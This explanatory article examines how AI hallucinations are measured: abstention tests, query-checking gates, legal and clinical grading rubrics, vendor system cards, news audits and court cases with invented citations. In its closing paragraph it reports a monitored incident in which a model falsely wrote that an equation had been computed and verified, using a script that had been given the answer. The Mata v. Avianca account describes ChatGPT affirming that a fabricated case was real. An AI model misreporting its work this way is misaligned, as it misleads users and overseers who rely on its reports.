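Search often finds a page on the right subject that lacks the answer. In September 2026, Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested this with pairs of web pages that were identical except for one row. Only one page in each pair showed the requested fact, but both included a tempting substitute, such as an old price when the question asked for the current one. When the fact was missing, the correct response was to leave the field blank.

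The test also compared models with and without an instruction to return a blank for missing fields and not to guess. These are some of the counts of invented answers on pages where the fact was missing:

| Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
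| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

Across all 16 models, the share of invented answers fell from 70.7% to 20.2%, and every model improved. Three paid services designed to extract data from web pages also received the instruction, but they were no more reliable than a general model that had it. The best of them, ScrapeGraphAI, invented 7 of 31 answers, and Firecrawl invented 24 of 36, more than any of the models.

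Each model had only one run, so small differences between models mean little. Earn an Honest Dollar is also a marketplace where AI agents buy and sell services of this kind. More importantly, the published counts cover only pages without the answer, so they show that missed abstentions fell sharply but not whether over-refusal rose. Over-refusal would be easy to measure with the paired pages.

### An instruction and a gate

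If a plain instruction prevents most errors, a more elaborate component has to be compared with the instruction. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, did this for a "gate", software that blocks an answer when a risk score is too high. The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1: agreement between three sampled answers (*A*), similarity to the answer when the question is reworded (*P*), and the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text (*C*). The gate blocks the answer if

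1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55

Hintsanen tested all four combinations of gate and instruction on 50 questions. Ten were answerable. The model should have declined the other 40, because the supplied text was missing, lacked the answer or contradicted itself, or because the prompt pressed for a confident answer that the evidence could not support. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all 50 questions. Most were answers to questions that the model should have declined.

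| Model | Neither | Gate only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 24% | 6% | 4% |

Combining the two mechanisms looks much better than using no safeguard, but it prevented only one more error in 150 trials than the instruction alone. Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, although the instruction alone reached zero on two of the three models. Even a score of zero is weak evidence of reliability when the test has only 50 questions.

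The gate did worst when two sources disagreed. The GPT-4o models usually chose one source's answer and repeated it consistently. With *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26, for example, the score is 0.54, just low enough to pass. The instruction led both GPT-4o models to decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone blocked none.

A second test provides better evidence for the gate. It used 100 questions with no supplied text and counted every answer as an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 62 questions with the instruction but all 100 with the gate. This shows that software can enforce a refusal when a weak model ignores its instructions. However, one line of code that declined whenever the supplied text was empty would also have scored 100%, without sampling any extra answers.

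Text that is relevant but incomplete is harder to handle. With no safeguard, GPT-4o mini answered three of the ten questions whose supplied text was on the right topic but lacked the answer. These groups are too small to show whether partial information is worse than none. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 350 short questions that test models' memory. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than questions about obscure real ones. The researchers suspect that a model guesses when it has learned a little about the subject, because the guess might be right.

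### Rules that every query must pass

The best case for architectural claims comes from systems that check every output against fixed rules. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes one for business databases. A manager asks a question in English, a language model turns it into a query in SQL, a database language, and the database returns a figure. The figure can look authoritative even if the query was wrong. For example, a query that counts the lines on repair orders instead of the orders themselves will count a three-line order three times.

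GROUND gives the model a list of approved definitions, such as how the company calculates service revenue, and the access rule for the person asking. For instance, a regional manager may see only that region's dealers. Before any query runs, software checks that it uses real tables, approved formulas, the required filters and the access rule. If the query fails, the model can revise it up to three times or decline.

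Pillai compared four designs with the same model on 100 questions about an invented car-dealer business:

| Design | What the model received | Checks before the query ran |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Description of the database tables | None |
| Schema retrieval | Retrieved descriptions of relevant tables | None |
| Definitions only | Approved definitions, but no access rule | None |
| GROUND | Approved definitions and the access rule | All |

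GROUND had no errors in any of the six categories measured. The version with only the definitions broke the access rules on 35% to 47% of questions. GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the direct design and took 1.3 times as long. In further tests with trick questions and four models from three providers, GROUND never omitted a required filter or broke an access rule. But even the strongest model sometimes failed to reject an undefined measure or to ask what an ambiguous question meant, and weaker models got more results wrong.

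Those zeros are largely a result of the experiment's design. The same software blocks bad queries and marks them in the evaluation, so a query that wrongly passes the check is also counted as clean. The score therefore can't be used to find the check's mistakes, though this is not a reason to avoid using the check. Pillai partly addressed this problem by repeating the experiment on US vehicle-safety data, with correct queries written by hand.

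The comparison of access rules also changes two things at once. In the definitions-only design, the model had no information about which dealers' records the user was allowed to see. GROUND both supplied the rule and enforced it. Pillai argues that supplying information in the prompt cannot close this gap, but testing that would require a fifth design, with the access rule in the prompt and no checks. That design might break the rule only occasionally, but a company would still have good reason to enforce the rule in software if one leak could be serious.

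A query that breaks an access rule doesn't necessarily produce a hallucination. It may show a regional manager a national total that is correct but that the manager should not see. Pillai's list of hallucinations includes unsupported explanations, such as blaming a fall in revenue on staffing without evidence, but none of the checks on queries covers these.

### What a design can guarantee

A design can guarantee a property if software can determine whether each output has it and blocks every output that doesn't. The check must run every time, since an optional check didn't help in the PaperAnchor experiment. A design usually can't guarantee properties that depend on the meaning of a text this way, because the software that checks them also makes mistakes.

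| Software can guarantee that | Evaluators still have to count |
|---|---|
| Every cited case is in the database | Cases that do not support the claim or no longer apply |
| Every figure in an answer appears in the source | Figures attached to the wrong thing |
| The system declines when a search finds nothing | Answers based on passages that are not enough |
| Every query includes the user's access rule | Queries that answer a different question |

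A shop's payment software could reject any refund larger than the original price, whatever its AI assistant wrote, but the assistant could still tell a customer that the rejected refund was on its way. Engineers can test a guarantee like the refund limit by trying to break it, and one failure shows that it does not hold. To measure the remaining errors, such as the false message, they need to count them in a sample of real questions. They also need to count refusals, because a strict rule may block good answers too.

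## Grading finished professional work for errors that matter

Some evaluators grade the finished document instead of just counting errors, because a simple count gives a wrong page number the same weight as a wrong deadline. They check whether the document contains everything it should and whether any error would mislead the person relying on it. The studies below mostly count a statement as a hallucination if the supplied documents do not support it.

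### A legal benchmark with a hallucination gate

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, published its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks modelled on what a law firm partner asks of a junior lawyer. The AI agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of client documents, some irrelevant. In one task, about a fictional $458 million takeover, the agent has to find the contracts with terms that take effect when the company changes hands, and write a memo on the risks.

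For each task, experts wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a document either meets or fails. The takeover rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, on matters such as the facts, the money at stake and the recommended action.

With a rubric, graders can count omissions, which a claim support rate doesn't measure. If one of the target company's licences stops being exclusive after a takeover, a memo that doesn't mention this fails the criterion covering it, even if everything in the memo is accurate.

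But a memo could meet all 57 criteria and still describe a contract clause that doesn't exist. In Harvey's studies, hallucinations were a major reason legal experts preferred one otherwise thorough response to another. Artificial Analysis therefore worked with Harvey to add a hallucination check to its own version of the test. Its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks, five from each of 24 areas of law.

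Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains the grading. The rubrics have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. Three models, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, each judge every criterion. A separate check compares the document with the client's files in two steps:

- A "lister" judge lists statements that seem false and quotes the evidence.
- A "skeptic" judge looks at each one again, upholds or dismisses it, and decides how serious it is.

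The check covers statements that contradict the files, content attributed to a file that does not contain it, and specific claims about the case that have no basis in the files. A hallucination counts as material if it would mislead a reader on substance, and an error counts as minor if it is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

A task's score is the share of the three judges who pass the document on every criterion. If two judges pass it on everything and the third fails it on one criterion, the task scores two-thirds. A single material hallucination makes the score zero, but minor hallucinations don't affect it.

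These are some of the results in December 2026, with each model at its maximum effort setting except Grok 4.7, which ran at "xhigh":

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
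| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it also had the most material hallucinations, about 56 times as many per task as Astra for Law. Someone choosing by the rubric alone would have picked it. GPT-6 Astra had very few hallucinations but more missing or inadequate content, so the two kinds of error need to be counted separately.

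As with claim support rates, the average doesn't show how many documents contain an error. If Muse Spark's hallucinations were scattered at random, about 19% of its documents would have none. That share would be higher if the hallucinations were clustered.

### How much of the low score comes from the gate

Even the best model scored only 20.8%, mostly because a document must meet every criterion. Astra for Law had 0.03 hallucinations per task, or three or four in 120 tasks, so the hallucination gate lowered its score by at most about 3 points. Without the gate, it would have scored no higher than about 24%.

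A model that meets 94.4% of criteria fails about three in a typical rubric of 55. If failures were independent, it would meet all 55 only 4% of the time (0.944⁵⁵). Astra for Law met every criterion much more often, probably because failures cluster. An agent that overlooks one legal issue can fail every criterion about it and still produce a perfect document for the next task.

Task pass rates were also low before the gate existed. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that on the July version, the best model met 93.6% of criteria but passed only 14.2% of tasks, and 13 of the 28 models passed none.

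For models that hallucinate more, the gate probably matters a lot. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) also uses Harvey's 120 private tasks and requires documents to meet every criterion, but it has no hallucination gate:

| Model | Material hallucinations per task | Score with the gate (Artificial Analysis) | Score without it (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.05 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
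| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 8.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen4 Max | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |

The three GPT models, which rarely hallucinated, got similar scores on both boards. Qwen4 Max and Grok 4.7 scored about half as high with the gate as without it, which is consistent with the gate voiding many of their otherwise perfect documents. But Vals AI warns that the two boards' results are not comparable because they use different judges and agent tools. Claude Fable 5.2's results support this warning, because it hallucinated about as often as Grok but scored higher on the board with the gate.

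Grupen and colleagues defend the all-or-nothing rule by arguing that a report with eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. That is a good argument for failing a report that misses a risk. But the criteria also cover formatting, so a memo with one formatting fault that a partner could fix in a minute gets the same zero as one that misses half the issues. Artificial Analysis also reports how often documents miss at most one or two criteria, which is more useful to a firm that expects to correct drafts.

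The rule also makes the score sensitive to mistakes in the rubric. According to Vals AI, Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. Before that, up to 17 of the 120 tasks could have been impossible to pass.

### Who checks, and who wrote the test

Among the top fifteen entries, every OpenAI model had fewer than 0.1 material hallucinations per task, and every other company's model had at least 0.36. The difference may be real, but the hallucination checker, GPT-6 Sol, is also an OpenAI model and may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. Artificial Analysis chose it after comparing several checkers, and found little sign that the three rubric judges favoured their own companies' models. Having lawyers check a sample of the same documents would be a stronger test.

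The skeptic judge also dismisses anything doubtful, so the check probably misses some hallucinations. That caution is reasonable when one false alarm would void a perfect document. The check also leaves out the law itself, so it would not count an agent's citation of a case that doesn't exist, an error that has occurred in real court filings.

Harvey has a commercial interest in how people define good legal work. Bob Ambrogi of LawNext, a lawyer and journalist, points out that the tasks reflect choices by Harvey's team, though he doesn't think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Harvey is also a customer for the product at the top of the table. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes that product as its Astra model with settings, tools and context for legal work, and names Harvey among the companies that can build on it. The product leads the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra by about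 6 points. With 120 tasks, a score near 20% has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

### Errors in clinical notes

Doctors have graded AI-written notes in a similar way, but sentence by sentence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 set-ups, which differed mostly in their instructions or steps, on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes.

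Two doctors, from a pool of 50, reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

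| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues found so many more omissions than hallucinations that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. They stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true when comparing single errors. The difference in number is hard to see from the percentages because hallucinations are given as a share of note sentences and omissions as a share of transcript sentences. Counting both per note makes them comparable.

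The most common hallucinations were invented facts (43%), followed by statements that denied something clinically relevant (about 30%). Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, the part of the note that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

The 1.47% rate is an average over good and bad set-ups, so it doesn't describe any one system. In one set-up, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 for a set-up without the extra step. Those 25 made up 30% of all the major hallucinations in the study.

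The best set-ups did far better. One had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in its 25 notes, and another had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues describe results like these as better than human error rates reported elsewhere. But in their own comparison, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI-written notes. The team also improved its instructions by testing them repeatedly on the same consultations, so the best results may not carry over to new ones. And 25 notes are too few to rule out occasional major omissions.

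All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving, and the version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer work of this kind is scarce. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only one analysed the risk to patients. The checklist also reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

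A 2026 study of stroke care, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, did grade harm on a three-point scale, and it also measured hallucinations and omissions. Across six language models, the mean hallucination rate was 33.6% when a model worked alone and 20.6% when several agents divided the work. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. These figures are for treatment advice, which requires the model to reason about what to do, so they don't show whether newer systems write more accurate notes than GPT-4 did.

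### Weighting errors by severity

An evaluator who wants a single number can give each grade of error a weight and add them up:

weighted error score = Σ (weight × number of errors of that grade)

The gate in LAB-AA is an extreme version of this. A single material hallucination fails the whole task, so a memo with one scores the same as a memo with five. Minor hallucinations don't affect the score, although a client who noticed thirty of them might reasonably stop trusting the memo.

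Weights can decide which system looks better. Here are the two best set-ups in the clinical study again, with *w* as the weight of a major hallucination and 1 as the weight of a major omission:

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Weighted score | If *w* = 1 | If *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 8 | 1 | 10 | *w* + 10 | 11 | 30 |
| Experiment 11 | 2 | 0 | 2*w* | 2 | 40 |

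A lower score is better, so Experiment 11 beats Experiment 8 unless a major hallucination is more than ten times as bad as a major omission. Few doctors would probably weight hallucinations that heavily, so the result is fairly secure. If Experiment 8 had only two major omissions, the order would have changed at the point where a major hallucination counts as twice as bad as a major omission, and reasonable doctors could have disagreed about which experiment did better.

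Neither project measured harm, and both the weights and the grades they apply to are judgements. In LAB-AA, a language model decides whether a hallucination is material, and that decision can move a task from full marks to zero. In the clinical study, two of the study's authors scored how much damage the major errors could do, on a scale from a brief inconvenience for one patient to the deaths of several. They combined this score with how often each kind of error occurred. The "medium" frequency band covered anything from 10% to 60%, so an error could become six times less frequent without changing the grade.

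The same mistake can also deserve different grades in different documents. Stating a notice period as 60 days instead of 30 could be disastrous if the client must give notice next month, but harmless if the contract has already ended. A grader therefore has to know how the reader will use the document, which a test can only partly specify.

As with penalties for wrong answers, evaluators can publish the error counts and let readers apply their own weights. They should also report how often two graders independently choose the same grade. If lawyers often disagree about which hallucinations are material, a score that depends on that distinction will be unreliable, even if every error they flagged is a real hallucination.

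### Errors that a reviewer might catch

Both projects grade drafts. LAB's tasks require work that a partner could review, and Asgari and colleagues define a major error by what could happen if nobody corrected it. The harm an error causes in practice also depends on whether a reviewer would have caught it and whether anyone would have acted on it, which grading a task can't show.

Reviewers may catch some kinds of error much more often than others. A doctor who has just seen the patient may well notice an invented symptom, but spotting an omission means remembering something that isn't on the page. Suppose, using invented catch rates, that doctors caught 90% of the major hallucinations in the clinical study and half of the major omissions. About 2 hallucinations and 32 omissions would remain per 100 notes, raising the ratio of omissions to hallucinations from 3 to 1 to 16 to 1. A ranking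 of errors by severity in the draft can therefore differ a lot from their ranking after review.

Some of the remaining errors would have no effect. A wrong dose in a note matters if a colleague prescribes from it, but not if the patient has already stopped taking the drug. In the takeover task, an overlooked contract matters less if the other side's lawyers raise it before the deal closes.

Hospitals have to decide how much to rely on review before they have such data. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a system for several hospitals in Taiwan that drafts the notes nurses use when they change shifts. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers tightened the instructions and required a nurse to check and confirm every note, but judged the remaining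 risk unacceptable for vital signs. They now display the recorded values without passing them through the model.

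## Errors recorded in everyday use

Evidence about a system's errors after release comes mainly from tests that developers run on their models using real users' conversations, audits of public chatbots by outside organisations, and lists that a few people keep of incidents in which an error caused trouble. The developers' tests below mostly count false statements, whether or not a source supports them. The audits also count poor sourcing, and the list of court cases mostly covers citations of decisions that don't exist.

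### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in each model's answers. These are OpenAI's results with web browsing switched on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
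| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (fast version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made at least one major error in 4.8% of its answers, a figure that excludes answers with only minor errors. The share of incorrect claims, 4.5%, includes minor errors. The model made about 7.5 claims per answer, so there were roughly 34 incorrect claims per 100 answers. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one.

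To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge the same claims, and the grader agreed with them 75% of the time. Staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since GPT-5 also found far more errors than most annotators in the study of medical replies. But the agreement rate doesn't give the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so readers can't use it to correct the published error rates. The 25% disagreement rate is also large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The finding that GPT-5 Thinking made fewer errors than o3 is more reliable than either model's exact rate.

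OpenAI ran a similar test for the GPT-5.2 system card in December 2025. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives the figures, which include a new result for GPT-5 Thinking:

| Model and date of test | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December | 1.5% | 8.8% |
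| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between August and December, GPT-5 Thinking's share of incorrect claims fell by three-quarters, while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the test, perhaps by dividing answers into more claims or choosing different prompts. In the December test, the share of incorrect claims fell by about 27% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the 4.5% from August would overstate that fall as more than 80%.

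OpenAI also described the December results in two ways. In the system card, it rated GPT-5.2 on par with its predecessors or slightly better. In the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, it advertised 30% fewer answers with errors than GPT-5.1. A fall from 8.8% to 5.8% can reasonably be called slight, at three percentage points, or large, at about a third. GPT-5.1 was also an easier comparison than GPT-5, because it had done worse.

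### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026, OpenAI began to report results on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes the company's figures, which show that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's and its answers were 18% less likely to contain an error.

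According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. OpenAI presumably means that each claim was 23% less likely to be wrong, since the literal reading would require at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims to have been wrong. If errors are independent, about a quarter more claims per answer would account for the difference between the two figures. Users got more correct facts from each answer but had almost as much reason to check it.

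For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported how often new answers in flagged conversations contained any factual error and how often they repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and reports that Astra did substantially better than Sol on overall errors and significantly better on repeated ones. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason.

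In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 on three sets of prompts: flagged conversations, conversations that depend heavily on facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. As judged by an AI grader, Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Error rates for Luna, the smaller model, were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets, so the choice of prompts could double the measured improvement.

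OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. A conversation enters the set only if a user thinks an earlier model made a mistake and reports it, so the set contains an unusual number of questions that models find hard. It also leaves out errors that were too convincing for users to notice, which may be the most harmful ones. Estimating a rate for all conversations from the rate on flagged ones would require knowing how common such conversations are and how often the model errs in the rest. OpenAI has a method for estimating rates in ordinary traffic, called deployment simulation, but the hallucination sections of these two cards don't use it.

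Flagged conversations can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose models A and B are tested on the same 1,000 questions and each consistently gets 50 wrong, but they have only 10 of those wrong questions in common. Users of A flag all 50 of its errors. When a developer tests both models on the flagged questions, A gets all 50 wrong and B gets 10 wrong, so B appears to make 80% fewer errors even though the two are equally accurate on the full set. How much this affects OpenAI's comparisons depends on which models produced the flagged answers, which the cards describe only as prior models. The measure of repeated errors is especially prone to this problem.

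The flagged set is still useful for checking whether a new model has stopped making mistakes that bothered people. It also contains more errors than a random sample of the same size, which makes differences between models easier to detect.

### Astra's changing hallucination rate

The most widely reported hallucination rate for Astra, 4.2%, very likely counts false statements about the model's own abilities, such as claiming to have access to a tool that it lacks. It probably doesn't come from user conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the figure under alignment as the result of an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%, or 2.9 times as high. Elsewhere, the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination" test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which suggests that both results come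 from the same kind of test. If so, comparing Astra's 4.2% with the 4.5% of claims that GPT-5 Thinking got wrong would be meaningless.

The figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate was 4.2% on the afternoon of 3 September, 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again by the following evening. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

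That is a reasonable explanation for small changes, but a few percentage points matter a lot when the rate is 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. The margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 0.6 with 5,000. Without knowing the number of items, a reader can't tell how much of a change could be due to chance.

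### Audits of public chatbots

Outside audits keep developers from choosing their own tests, but the auditors still choose the questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists asked about the news in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers from the spring of 2025.

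They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Some answers had both kinds of problem, which is why the two figures add up to more than 45%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about a third.

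Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) treats every significant problem counted in the headline figure as an error, although an answer with a missing attribution may be entirely true. The 20% figure is closer to a rate of erroneous answers. Bersin, an analyst of the human resources industry, also concludes that public chatbots will probably never be as trusted or useful as specialised products such as Harvey and Galileo. His own company sells Galileo. The study tested no specialised products, so it can't support that comparison.

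The graders also had a stake in the result, because the assistants summarise the broadcasters' journalism and compete with them for readers. Their judgements may still be right, but the rates would be more convincing if a second set of graders with no such interest confirmed them. The rates apply to questions the broadcasters chose and to assistants that are now well over a year old.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, which can reveal changes in their answers that a single round of questions would miss. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact's team manually annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics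 such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In one case, a model abandoned a coherent answer. Disrupts' headline, *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, presented these mixed results simply as a failure.

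Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, which is enough to show how often an answer changes, but the sample is still only 22 questions. If a policy change makes one question hard, that question can produce 70 errors per chatbot. An overall error rate would then depend more on the choice of questions than on the chatbot, so results for each question are more useful.

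*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports more favourable results from an audit by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The two organisations wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

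These results don't contradict the broadcasters' findings, because well-known false stories are a different test from everyday news questions, and the audits took place more than a year apart. Including search engines was a strength of the NPR audit because it allowed AI systems to be compared with an alternative people already use. A 20% error rate would be an improvement for a user whose usual alternative is wrong 40% of the time, but not for one whose alternative is wrong 5% of the time.

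### Court filings with invented citations

Audits record wrong answers but not what people did with them. Court records sometimes show this, because judges investigate and publish their findings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal dealt with material that AI had apparently invented. Most entries concern citations of cases that don't exist, but false quotations and other invented material also qualify. The database leaves out fake citations that no court has written about. It grew from about 120 decisions in May 2025 to more than 500 by the end of the year.

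*Mata v. Avianca*, an early and well-known case, shows how such errors get through. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging a knee injury, and Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents against dismissal. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief and filed it in March 2023 without checking the cases it cited.

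Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written these too. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and ChatGPT had said it was. Six of the cases turned out to be invented.

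In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake decisions. He dismissed Mata's suit the same day because it was filed too late. The invented cases therefore probably didn't change who won, but they wasted the other side's and the court's time and damaged the lawyers' reputations.

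Two people could have stopped the error before filing by looking up the cases in a legal database, which is how opposing counsel caught it. The judge also criticized the lawyers for standing by the cases after Avianca questioned them, and suggested that they would have been in a very different position if they had admitted the error early. A sanction therefore reflects how people responded to an error as well as the error itself, so the size of a fine is a poor measure of how serious a hallucination was.

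### Counts without a total

Each entry in Charlotin's database is good evidence that invented material reached a court. The database gives a minimum count of such cases. It can't be used to calculate the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI or how many invented citations courts miss.

For the same reason, a rising count doesn't show that AI tools are becoming less reliable. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

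| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that courts catch and write about | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 600 |

Recorded cases rise sixfold, although the error rate halves and affected filings rise by only half. Better detection accounts for most of the increase. Detection has probably improved in reality too, since lawyers now know that checking an opponent's citations may give them an advantage. The count could also fall without any improvement in accuracy, for example if judges stopped writing about a problem that had become routine.

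Incident records also over-represent errors that are easy to prove, such as citations of cases that don't exist. Misdescriptions of real cases are harder to prove because lawyers can argue about them. If lawyers moved to research products that link only to real cases, invented citations could become rare, while the misdescriptions that Magesh and colleagues found in such products could continue and go mostly unrecorded.

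Developers can more easily supply a total because they can log every session. The GPT-5.6 system card describes incidents that OpenAI's monitoring software found in its staff's use of the model. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model had not done the calculation. When the user challenged it, the model found that the script had been given the expected answer. OpenAI describes the rates of such behaviour as low. If it published the number of confirmed false reports and the number of sessions monitored, readers could judge that for themselves, although they would also need to know how many false reports the monitor misses.

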